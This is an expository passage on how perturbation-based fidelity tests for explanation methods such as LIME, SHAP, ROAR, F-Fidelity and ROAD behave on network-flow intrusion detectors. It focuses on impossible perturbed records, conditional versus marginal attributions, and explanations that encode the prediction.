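A flow's packets have a minimum length of 40 bytes, a mean of 60 and a maximum of 80. A tester removes the maximum by replacing it with the average maximum across the dataset, which is 50. The altered record has a mean greater than its maximum, which no traffic could produce. The model still returns a score for it, and the fidelity test treats the change in score as the effect of the maximum.

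Impossible records are easy to create because the columns of a flow record all summarise the same packets. Switching a flow from TCP to UDP, for example, leaves it with TCP flags, which UDP does not have. If the tester removes a TCP flow's protocol by replacing the one-hot columns with their means, the flow may become 0.8 TCP, 0.15 UDP and 0.05 ICMP. A decision tree that splits the TCP column at 0.5 still treats this as an ordinary TCP flow, so the removal has no effect, whereas a neural network multiplies its TCP weights by 0.8.

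Even the running example has this problem. Suppose the scaled duration of 0.1 means 12 seconds, and the slowest flow in the training data sent one packet per minute. Setting the packet rate to its minimum then produces a record of a 12-second flow with a fifth of a packet.

Replacing all the columns at once solves only part of the problem. The column averages of the minimum, mean and maximum lengths are always in the right order, but the average number of bytes in a flow need not equal the average packet count times the average packet length. If one flow has 2 packets of 50 bytes and another has 10 packets of 1,000 bytes, the averages are 6 packets, 525 bytes per packet and 5,050 bytes in total, but 6 × 525 is 3,150.

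### Why the model's output there is hard to interpret

Where the training data contain no records, a model's output depends on how the learning method extrapolates. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019; later expanded with Zhou) use this extrapolation to explain why permutation importance can mislead. Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error grows. Each record gets a value from another record, as in a fidelity test that draws replacements from the column. In a medical dataset, shuffling pregnancy status would make the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of retired children and include SHAP among the affected methods.

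To show the mechanism, Hooker and Mentch generated 200 records with two strongly correlated columns, x₁ and x₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ was irrelevant. They trained a random forest on the records and repeated the experiment 100 times. The forests' predictions depended mainly on x₁ among the real records, but on both columns in the empty corners, where one column is high and the other low.

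Each tree in the forest divides the space into boxes and predicts the average target of the training records in each box. No training records lie near (0.9, 0.1), so the box containing that point must extend to records near one end of the diagonal or the other. Some trees therefore predict about 0.9 and others about 0.1. If the trees split evenly, the forest's output is 0.5. Changing x₂ from 0.9 to 0.1 would then lower the output from 0.9 to 0.5, and the test would measure a large effect for an irrelevant column.

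Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on data of the same kind and found that outputs varied between networks much more away from the data than near it. A perturbation effect measured away from the data therefore partly reflects chance differences in training.

Impossible records do not distort permutation importance for linear models. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, a column's expected permutation importance depends only on its coefficient and its spread, however strongly it correlates with other columns. The model applies the same coefficients to every record, possible or not, so the fifth of a packet in the running example does no harm.

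They also simulated ten features with known coefficients, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Linear regression ranked all ten correctly. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. Without the correlation, all three types of model ranked the features correctly. The problem therefore arises only when a flexible model is combined with dependent columns, as is common in intrusion detection.

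Hooker and Mentch judge importance against the process that generated the data, and by that standard the effect of x₂ is an error. But the forest's output in the empty corner changes with x₂, so the perturbation describes the forest correctly. A model may behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, and researchers disagree about whether an explanation should cover both.

### Rules for flow records

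One response is to write rules that define a possible flow and check every altered record against them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues use four families of rules.

| Family | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Each value is one that its column allows | Durations are never negative, and exactly one protocol column is 1 |
| Order | Related statistics keep their order | Minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum packet length, and the standard deviation is at most the range |
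| Protocol gate | Fields that do not apply to the protocol are zero | A UDP flow has no TCP flags |
| Derived field | A calculated column matches its sources | Packet-length range = maximum − minimum |

A record that obeys all the declared rules is rule-valid, but it may still be impossible. Suppose a flow has two packets, 40 and 80 bytes long. Changing the mean from 60 to 70 keeps it between the minimum and the maximum, so the record passes the order rule, even though the mean of those two packets can only be 60.

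El-Mahmoud and colleagues therefore define two further properties. A record is reconstructable if some valid packet trace or raw flow record would produce it after feature extraction and preprocessing. The two-packet flow with a mean of 70 is not reconstructable. A record is support-consistent if it looks plausible compared with a named set of real records, according to a stated score and threshold.

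A record can have either of these properties without the other. A new kind of attack is reconstructable, since someone has just sent it, but it may look nothing like the reference data. The two-packet flow with a mean of 60.5 is so close to a real record that it would probably get a high plausibility score, though no packets could produce it.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025) use a standard close to support-consistency in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*. They generate altered network flows that a detector would classify as benign, and they want these flows to be plausible, meaning that the flows follow the distribution of the original data. Their generator adds Gaussian noise to numerical columns and switches categorical columns between whole categories, so it never produces a fractional protocol. This kind of generator can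 learn the usual relations between columns, but nothing in the method guarantees that each output obeys them.

### What a method gains by staying within the rules

As an example, two hypothetical detectors both score a flow by the spread of its packet lengths, divided by 100. The range detector reads the spread from the column that stores the range. The subtraction detector does not use that column and calculates maximum − minimum instead. The record has a minimum of 40, a mean of 60, a maximum of 80 and a range of 40.

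| Change | Rule-valid | Range detector | Subtraction detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Maximum to 50 | No | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Range to 10 | No | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Maximum to 70, range to 30 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two detectors give the same output on every rule-valid record, so real flows cannot be used to distinguish them. But when a test changes one column at a time, one detector responds only to changes in the range, while the other does not respond to them.

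Suppose an explanation method sends only rule-valid queries, and two models give the same output for every such query. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that the method must then return the same explanation for both models, given the same record and the same random draws.

The proof compares the two runs query by query. Both start from the same record and random draws, so the first query is the same. That query is rule-valid, so the two models return the same output. The method chooses its next query from the information it has so far, which is the same in both runs, so the second query is the same too. The same reasoning applies to each later query, so both runs stop at the same point and produce the same explanation.

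A partial converse also holds. If the reply to a single rule-breaking query can influence the explanation, then changing that reply can produce a different explanation even when all the rule-valid replies stay the same. An example with two actual classifiers requires one that can produce each set of replies, as the two detectors above do.

"The same replies" covers everything the method obtains from the model, which for Integrated Gradients means gradients. The two detectors have equal scores on all rule-valid records, but their gradients differ even at the original record. The range detector's gradient is 0.01 for the range and 0 for the maximum, and the subtraction detector's is 0 for the range and 0.01 for the maximum. Each of these gradients describes how the score would change if one column changed alone, which the derived-field rule forbids. Integrated Gradients can therefore distinguish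 the detectors without evaluating either one on an impossible record.

For methods that use random draws, El-Mahmoud and colleagues define the leakage Λ as the probability that at least one query in a run breaks a rule. If models f and g agree on rule-valid queries and both runs use the same draws, then

probability that the explanations differ ≤ the smaller of Λ(f) and Λ(g)

The bound is useful only when violations are extremely rare. If LIME uses 1,000 altered copies and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, the probability Λ that at least one copy breaks a rule exceeds 99.99%, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The explanations might still be nearly identical, since only about 1% of the copies break a rule.

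The result extends to fidelity scores, because a perturbation test also sends altered records to the model. El-Mahmoud and colleagues treat the explanation method and the test as one procedure. If every query from both is rule-valid, two models that agree on those queries get the same fidelity score. If the test uses an impossible record and the reply affects the score, the model's behaviour on rule-valid records no longer determines the score, even when the explanation method itself avoids such records.

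The theorem guarantees consistency between models, not accuracy. A fixed ranking for every flow would satisfy it, just as it would achieve perfect coverage.

### Results on four datasets

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built "protocol-aware" versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They compared these with the standard versions on NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost.

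Protocol-aware LIME draws a protocol at random according to its frequency in the training data. It then draws the other categorical values from training records with that protocol and adds Gaussian noise to the numerical columns. A repair step fixes the remaining violations by restoring the order of the statistics, setting inapplicable fields to zero and recalculating derived fields. The method then runs the model and fits LIME's usual regression.

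The other methods get less protection. Kernel SHAP repairs its altered records in the same way, but the versions of SHAP for trees and neural networks only switch to benign background data. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use a real training record near the decision threshold as their reference instead of zeros. Protocol-aware Integrated Gradients also moves the numerical features along a line first, then switches each categorical feature in one step. This avoids fractional protocols, but the path can still include contradictory records. For example, if the reference is a UDP flow and the record is a TCP flow, the path passes through UDP flows with a growing share of SYN packets, even though UDP has no SYN packets.

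The study measured fidelity by replacing top-ranked features with their column means and correlating the drop in the true class's score with the size of the attributions. The table gives the correlations for LIME, with the standard version first.

| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | −0.05 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.14 → 0.38 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 → −0.05 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
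| UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 → −0.14 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 → −0.30 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.31 → −0.07 |

The five sign changes include all four comparisons on the neural network. In three of the five, one of the two values is within 0.07 of zero, so the sign change alone means little. Some changes are large, though, such as the fall from 0.49 to −0.30. The protocol-aware version scored higher in five comparisons, lower in six and the same in one.

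The ranking of the four methods on the neural network also changed, because DeepLIFT overtook Integrated Gradients once both used the new reference record. SHAP stayed first, though its average fell from 0.63 to 0.62, and LIME stayed last, with its average falling from 0.28 to −0.07.

A lower score here does not show that the protocol-aware explanation is worse. The test still replaces features with column means, which can break the rules that the explanation method now follows. An explanation that describes the model well on possible flows may poorly predict the model's response to impossible ones. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that mean replacement can violate relations between columns, but did not measure how often it did.

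Another weakness of the fidelity score is that it compares the absolute size of an attribution with the signed fall in the model's score for the class. When a feature counts against the class, replacing it tends to raise the model's score, so a correct explanation that gives the feature a large negative attribution gets a lower fidelity score.

The study also measured repeatability, the overlap between the top features when LIME explains the same record several times. In six of the 12 comparisons, standard LIME had a perfect overlap of 1, which the protocol-aware version could not improve on, and the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. In the other six, all on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017, protocol-aware LIME was more repeatable. It also took much longer to compute, at about 1.7 seconds per explanation on the neural network, compared with 0.09 for standard LIME.

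Protocol-aware methods agreed with one another more than standard ones did, with an average rank correlation of 0.366 compared with 0.217. Some of this agreement comes from shared settings. Protocol-aware Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use the same network and choose their reference by the same rule, and their correlation with each other was above 0.9 on three datasets. El-Mahmoud and colleagues rightly do not count the agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

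Protocol-aware LIME combines new sampling with repair, so it is hard to tell how much of its change in scores comes from avoiding impossible flows. Repair can also produce different valid records from the same invalid one. A record with a minimum of 40, a mean of 60 and a maximum of 50 becomes valid if the repair raises the maximum to 60 or lowers the mean to 50, and the model may respond differently to each.

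Another team could not rerun the experiment exactly, because the paper leaves out the data splits, random seeds, explainer settings and the list of rules for each dataset. It also reports no uncertainty estimates for the correlations. The experiments support the claim that the choice of altered records can change a fidelity result substantially, but they do not yet show that rule-valid records produce more accurate explanations.

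### Keeping the changes small

A tester can also try to avoid impossible records by changing real ones only slightly. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) used small changes to measure how stable SHAP attributions are for three tree-based detectors trained on CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices.

Tolay altered only nine continuous statistics: the packet rate, the time between packets, two measures of total size, and the minimum, maximum, average, standard deviation and variance of the packet lengths. Protocol indicators, flags and counts stayed fixed. The noise was scaled to 1% of each column's interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the column's values. Altered values could not be negative or fall outside the 0.5th to 99.5th percentiles of the validation data. Tolay then discarded any altered record that changed the predicted class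 or moved the attack probability by more than 0.05.

This left between 463 and 480 altered records per model, from 100 original records with ten attempts and at most five accepted copies each. The top five features overlapped by 0.87 on average for the decision tree, 0.89 for the random forest and 0.78 for XGBoost. Doubling the noise lowered these averages to 0.82, 0.86 and 0.75.

These limits prevent fractional protocol values and negative lengths, but Tolay reports no check of the relations between columns. For example, if the standard deviation of the lengths is 10, their variance must be 100, and adding separate noise to the two columns almost always breaks this relation. Noise can also put the statistics in the wrong order. When all packets in a flow have the same length, the minimum, average and maximum are equal, and independent noise of the same scale leaves them in the right order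 only one time in six. Tolay acknowledges that the altered records fall short of complete protocol-level traffic.

The violations are at least small, so the altered records stay close to real ones and the model extrapolates less. This makes the design reasonable for a stability test, but a fidelity test could not use it unchanged. The design discards every record that changes the attack probability by more than 0.05, which removes the large responses a fidelity test needs to measure.

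### Should an explanation describe the model or the data?

The disagreement about impossible records is clearest in research on SHAP. To calculate the value of a set of known features, SHAP must fill in the unknown ones. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional, draws them from the data without regard to the known features, which creates impossible records. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, draws only values that fit the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal ones as an approximation.

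Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the error was in the definition, not the approximation. They distinguish an object's properties in the world from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Packet lengths depend on one another in the world, but inside the computer each input is a separate cause of the output, so one can find out what an input does by setting it to a value and leaving the others unchanged.

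The main example from Janzing and colleagues has two yes/no columns that are always equal, each with a 1 in half the records. The model returns the first column and ignores the second. For the record (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. Marginal SHAP attributes the difference of 0.5 to the first column. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because knowing the second column reveals the first. Janzing and colleagues regard credit for an unused column as a plain error. They warn researchers against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates, and name Aas, Jullum and Løland as an example.

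They also tested both versions on linear models and found that marginal SHAP came closer to the correct attribution. This adds little to the argument, because they define the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is what marginal SHAP calculates for a linear model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional values. They object mainly that marginal SHAP runs the model on inputs unlike its training data, which leads to poor explanations. They also point out that models with different algebraic forms can behave identically on real data, as the range and subtraction detectors do. Conditional SHAP gives all these forms the same explanation because it uses only records that fit the data.

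In an experiment by Frye and colleagues, 10,000 artificial records had 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden yes/no value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An isolation forest, a common outlier detector, classified every record correctly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features received the five largest attributions. Marginal SHAP was wrong about a quarter of the time with almost no noise and two thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

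Frye and colleagues blame uncontrolled behaviour away from the data. However, an outlier detector ought to flag a record that mixes values from two others, because the mixture breaks the usual correlations. The detector was working properly, and the replacements created new outliers. Similarly, if an intrusion detector looks for unusual traffic, replacing almost any column of a benign flow might raise its score simply because the new value does not fit the others.

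Their standard of correctness also favours their own position, because it concerns why the record is unusual in the data, whereas Janzing and colleagues would want to know which inputs changed the forest's output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. For a rejected loan applicant, the bank's model matters, so they recommend marginal values. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the mean, in the order that each version of SHAP ranked them. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster.

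Their other case is biological research, where a scientist wants to understand the disease and could have used many models. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

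Chen and colleagues find uses for both marginal and conditional values, but consider being true to the model the best choice for most applications of explainable AI. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also treats both as useful, marginal values for sparse models and conditional values for highly correlated inputs.

Conditional values also have a practical drawback. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that they require an estimate of how the unknown features depend on the known ones. According to Chen and colleagues, Aas, Jullum and Løland draw the unknown features from a multivariate normal distribution, a Gaussian copula or an empirical distribution based on the data. A poor estimate can reintroduce impossible records.

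Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, even with perfect estimates, free and restricted shuffling measure different things. Their proof covers permutation importance and assumes squared error and a model that predicts perfectly. Shuffling a column freely measures the average squared change in output when the column varies independently of the others. Restricting the shuffle to values that fit the other columns measures the change when the column varies only as far as the others allow. In the example with two identical columns, neither can vary without the other, so the restricted measure is zero for both, including the one the model reads.

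An analyst who wants to know which property of the traffic caused an alert needs the same explanation for the range and subtraction detectors, because both react to the spread of packet lengths. An engineer may worry that a faulty exporter might write zeros into the range column, which makes a record that breaks the rules a realistic input. The engineer needs a different explanation for each detector, because this fault would stop one from raising alerts without affecting the other.

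The choice of replacement values in a fidelity test favors one side of this dispute. Chen and colleagues explain that replacing features with their means, as in the loan experiment, favors the ranking that marginal SHAP produces for a linear model. Conditional SHAP would do badly on such a test even with perfect estimates. Rule-valid replacements avoid the impossible records but cannot show which of two linked columns the model uses. A tester who uses them can report a combined effect for the maximum and the range but has no basis for dividing it between the two.

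## Can retraining or better imputation repair the test?

A perturbation test runs a trained model on altered records unlike any in its training data. A tester can address this by including altered records in the training data or by choosing replacement values that fit the rest of the record. Both remedies make the outputs easier to trust, but they change what the test measures.

### Removing features and retraining

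Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). To score one explanation method, the tester follows these steps:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every record in the training and test sets.
2. In each record, replace the highest-ranked share of features, say 30%, with a fixed value such as the mean.
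3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat for other shares, training several models for each because training results vary.

A larger fall in accuracy suggests a more faithful explanation. The new model learns to ignore the fixed value, so any fall should come from the information lost in the removal.

Retraining makes a big difference to perturbation tests on images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's errors therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

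They also tried artificial data with 16 columns, which is closer to a flow table. Each record was

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where the sign of z decides the class, η is noise that all the columns share, and ε is further noise. Only four entries of a differ from zero, so only four columns carry information about the class. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the columns in the worst possible order, with those four last. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until the first 12 columns had gone. They concluded that a test without retraining can approve of a completely wrong ranking.

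The formula suggests instead that both tests were right. The test without retraining showed that the original model uses the 12 other columns, and ROAR showed that a retrained model doesn't need them. The shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal, and a linear model can subtract it by comparing columns. The 12 columns carry no information about the class, but they help to measure the noise, so the fitted model gives them weight and removing them damages it. Retrained models manage without them because four columns are enough to separate the signal from the shared noise.

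Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the method explained, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on baselines for explanations, treats ROAR more as an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common formula because it intervenes on the model.

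*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) supports the dataset reading with a proof. Its example has two yes/no columns, and the label equals the first. A ranking that always puts the first column on top gets a perfect ROAR score whatever the model does, because the remaining column cannot predict the label. This ranking also beats one that changes with the model. So a good ROAR score does not show that the ranking contains any information about the model.

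ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 explanation methods and variants on three image datasets, with five removal shares and five training runs for each, which required training 1,350 networks. Tabular models train much faster, but explaining the training data may then take most of the computation. Explaining a million training flows with Kernel SHAP, at 200 altered samples each, takes 200 million model runs.

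### Two copies of the byte count

Correlated columns show the difference between the two models clearly. Suppose a dataset of network flows stores the byte count twice, as "bytes" and "octets", and also has a source port that is unrelated to the label. The attacks are exactly the flows over one megabyte, which make up half of the data. The original detector uses only "bytes". The table gives the accuracy after a tester replaces columns with fixed values.

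| Columns removed | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 50% | 100% |
| Octets | 100% | 100% |
| Source port | 100% | 100% |
| Bytes and source port | 50% | 100% |
| Bytes and octets | 50% | 50% |

Removing "bytes" makes the original detector fail, but a retrained detector uses "octets" instead and performs just as well. After one removal, ROAR therefore gives the same score to the correct explanation and to one that ranks the source port first. After two, it scores the ranking "bytes, octets" above "bytes, source port", although the original detector uses neither octets nor the source port. It is disputed whether an explanation should describe the model or the data, and ROAR measures how well it describes the data.

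Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant inputs are a problem and recommend repeating the test with many different shares of the inputs removed, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. This works if the explanation ranks all the copies highly. But a correct attribution gives "octets" a score of zero, so it could rank anywhere among the unused columns.

Their advice for models that select features helps more. They recommend masking the inputs that the original model is known to ignore before retraining. In the example, the retrained detector would then have no "octets" column to switch to, and removing "bytes" would lower its accuracy to 50%. In a decision tree, the ignored columns are those that appear in no split. Neural networks rarely ignore a column completely, and partial substitutes are harder to handle than exact copies. For instance, a retrained model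 can estimate the byte count from the packet count and the average packet length, and the original detector may use all three.

### When the gaps reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn from the pattern of removed features. Suppose an explanation ranks the packet rate first for every attack and the duration first for every benign flow. ROAR replaces each flow's top feature with that feature's mean. A retrained model can then classify every flow correctly by which column contains exactly the mean. Accuracy stays at 100%, so the explanation gets the worst possible score even if both features mattered to the original model.

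Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the class C, the altered record x′ and the mask M, which lists the removed features,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy that a retrained model can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last is the class information the mask would add if the altered record were already known. If the mask can be determined from the altered record, this last term is zero, and all the class information in the mask affects the score.

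To find out how much the masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 from the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one explanation method, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Values replaced with column means are especially easy to detect in a flow table. If the average flow has 6.37 packets, a flow with 6.37 packets must have had its packet count replaced, because real packet counts are whole numbers.

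### Fine-tuning once on random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the original model on records with features removed at random. Because the removals don't depend on any explanation, the copy learns to handle missing features without learning a particular explanation's pattern of removals, and one round of fine-tuning serves every method in the comparison.

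The test then removes a random selection of an explanation's top s features. For a record with M features, the number removed is

the smaller of αs and βM, rounded down

where α is 0.5 and β is 0.1 by default. The limit βM also applies during fine-tuning, so the test never creates more gaps than the copy has learned to handle. The tester repeats the random removal 50 times and calculates

FFid⁺ = (1 if the copy classifies the full record correctly, otherwise 0) − share of draws classified correctly

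A higher value is better. FFid⁻ does the same for the features outside the top s, where a lower value is better.

In a 43-column flow table, the limit is four columns. Each draw removes four features from a ten-feature explanation and two from a five-feature explanation. In the running example with three features, the limit rounds down to zero, so the test can't remove any.

Zheng and colleagues took reasonable explanations, replaced increasing shares of them with noise, and checked whether each test put the results in the right order. The table gives the rank correlation with that order, with signs adjusted so that 1 is perfect. "Partial removal" uses the same random selection but no fine-tuning.

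| Data and features removed | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, top features (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, top features (Grad-CAM) | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Boiler sensor readings, other features (Integrated Gradients) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| SST2 film reviews, top features (Integrated Gradients) | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

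ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. F-Fidelity ranked them better, but its ranking was still some way from perfect. For the first set of explanations, removing fewer features was enough, and fine-tuning did not improve this measure further.

None of the data was tabular. The boiler recordings come closest, with 20 sensor readings at each of 36 time steps, but the network processed them as sequences.

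Zheng and colleagues suggest a quick check of whether a model needs this treatment. Masking 10% of the input lowered the accuracy of an image network from 73% to 42%, and of a boiler network from 80% to 62%. The accuracy of a text network fell only from 82% to 80%, and plain removal already worked well on that network. A tester could run the same check on a flow detector in minutes.

Comparing two explanation methods on one image dataset took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Fine-tuning accounted for 2,925 seconds of the F-Fidelity total, so each further method would add about 550 seconds.

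A fine-tuned copy is closer to the original model than one trained from scratch, but it is still a different model. Zheng and colleagues found that masking more features during fine-tuning made the copy more robust, but also made its predictions agree less with the original's. If the byte count appears in two columns, "bytes" and "octets", random masking can teach the copy to use "octets" whenever "bytes" is missing. The test would then undervalue "bytes", the column that the original detector used. The published scores also count correct classifications, so a tester who wants to explain false alarms should replace the true labels with the original model's predictions.

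### Filling gaps from the other columns

Conditional imputation does not change the model and, like conditional SHAP, draws replacements that fit the remaining values. If a tester removes the byte count from a flow with 1,000 packets, the replacement should come from flows with about 1,000 packets.

The simplest way to fill in the missing values is to find the training flows most similar on the remaining columns and copy the values from one of them. Values copied from a single flow are consistent with one another, though they may still conflict slightly with the remaining columns. In a flood attack, the nearest flows are probably part of the same flood and have almost the same values, so the replacement changes the flow very little.

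Regression predicts each missing column from the others. The tester should add a randomly chosen prediction error to each result, because otherwise every imputed flow lies exactly on the fitted line and looks more regular than real traffic. Fitting a separate regression for every possible set of missing columns is impractical for wide tables, since a table with 43 columns has almost nine trillion such sets. A generative model trained to produce whole records can fill any set of gaps, but it needs more data and can still produce invalid flow records.

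More realistic values make the model's output easier to interpret, but they also preserve much of the removed feature's information. Suppose a detector's score is the standardised byte count x₁, and the packet count x₂ has a correlation of ρ with it. Both equal 2 in the record. If the relation is linear, the average replacement for x₁ is ρx₂, so the average drop in the score is

2 − 2ρ

The drop is 2 with no correlation, 0.2 with a correlation of 0.9, and 0 with an exact copy, even though the detector uses only the byte count. A small drop therefore does not mean that the detector ignores the byte count. Removing linked columns together gives only a combined result.

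A tester can also estimate the detector's average output without filling in the removed values. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) train a single surrogate model on randomly masked records to predict the class from the remaining features. If the tester trains it on the detector's outputs instead of the true labels, a good surrogate predicts the detector's average score for flows that share the remaining values. Conditional imputation estimates the same quantity by averaging over many draws, so correlated columns still compensate for removed ones.

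### What transfers from ROAD

Rong and colleagues developed ROAD (RemOve And Debias) to hide the mask and avoid retraining. Its method, noisy linear imputation, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the averages.

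On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. With a fixed replacement value, the correlation between the two rankings after retraining was −0.01. Noisy linear imputation raised it to 0.61. It also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first. They therefore dropped the retraining step, which cut the time for one explanation method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

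The weights do not transfer to tables. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, but neighbouring columns in a flow table may hold values as different as a port and a duration.

The analysis of the mask does apply to tables, because it makes no assumption about images. A tester can impute values using regression with random errors instead of neighbour averages, then train a classifier to guess which values are imputed. If the classifier does little better than chance, the mask is well hidden. Retraining may then be unnecessary, but this has to be tested for each table. Tabular models usually take little compute to train, so the tester can check on a sample whether the rankings with and without retraining agree.

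ROAD also shares a weakness with ROAR. Blurring an image attribution cannot add information about the model, but when Song and colleagues did this with a Gaussian filter, the average ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Blurring makes the test remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels, which destroys more of the picture. A flow table has no patches, but a ranking could gain a similar advantage if it made the test remove a column together with all its substitutes.

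### How an explanation can encode the prediction

A revealing mask can make a good explanation look bad in ROAR, and it can also make a useless explanation look excellent in tests that keep the chosen features and hide the rest. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a method that explains diagnoses by selecting the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither value is evidence for the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell the diagnosis from which feature the method selects.

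This happens in practice when one network selects features and another learns to predict from the selection. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained such a pair on handwritten digits with a method called L2X. The selector could show the predictor only one pixel, yet the predictor identified 96% of the digits. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

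The original detector, which never trained on these selections, cannot infer the label from which columns were selected. If the explanation for an attack selects a column that the detector ignores, removing that column leaves the score unchanged, so a comprehensiveness test without retraining shows that the explanation is unfaithful.

Encoding is harder to notice when the named features do matter. The next example adapts one by Puli and colleagues to network flows. A detector checks the protocol first. For a TCP flow, it gives an attack probability of 0.9 if the packet rate is high and 0.1 if it is low. For a UDP flow, it ignores the packet rate and applies the same rule to the packet size. Protocol, packet rate and packet size are independent, and each has two equally common values.

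An explanation that lists only the packet rate for TCP flows and only the packet size for UDP flows omits the protocol, even though the protocol determines which of the two affects the detector's output. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the detector treats every fast flow as suspicious.

SHAP gives this explanation if it reports only the top feature. For a fast TCP flow with small packets, SHAP attributes 0.30 to the packet rate, 0.20 to the protocol and −0.10 to the packet size. If the packets are large, the protocol gets 0 and the packet size gets 0.10. The property the detector checked ranks first for every flow, so the reported feature reveals the protocol.

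Puli and colleagues call an explanation encoding if its choice of features adds information about the label beyond those features' values. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) separates two forms of this problem. In the first, the choice reveals the label, and in the second, it reveals the values of features that the explanation leaves out. Hiding the protocol is an example of the second.

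Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath describe another way a selection can mislead. SHAP, LIME and similar methods explain one class at a time, so a user who sees only the features that favour the class overestimates its probability. In the running example, keeping the packet rate and the SYN-flag ratio but setting the duration to zero raises the attack score from the full record's 0.85 to 0.87. The effect can be much larger. A hospital note that says "denies chest pain" could suggest a higher risk if the explanation leaves out "denies".

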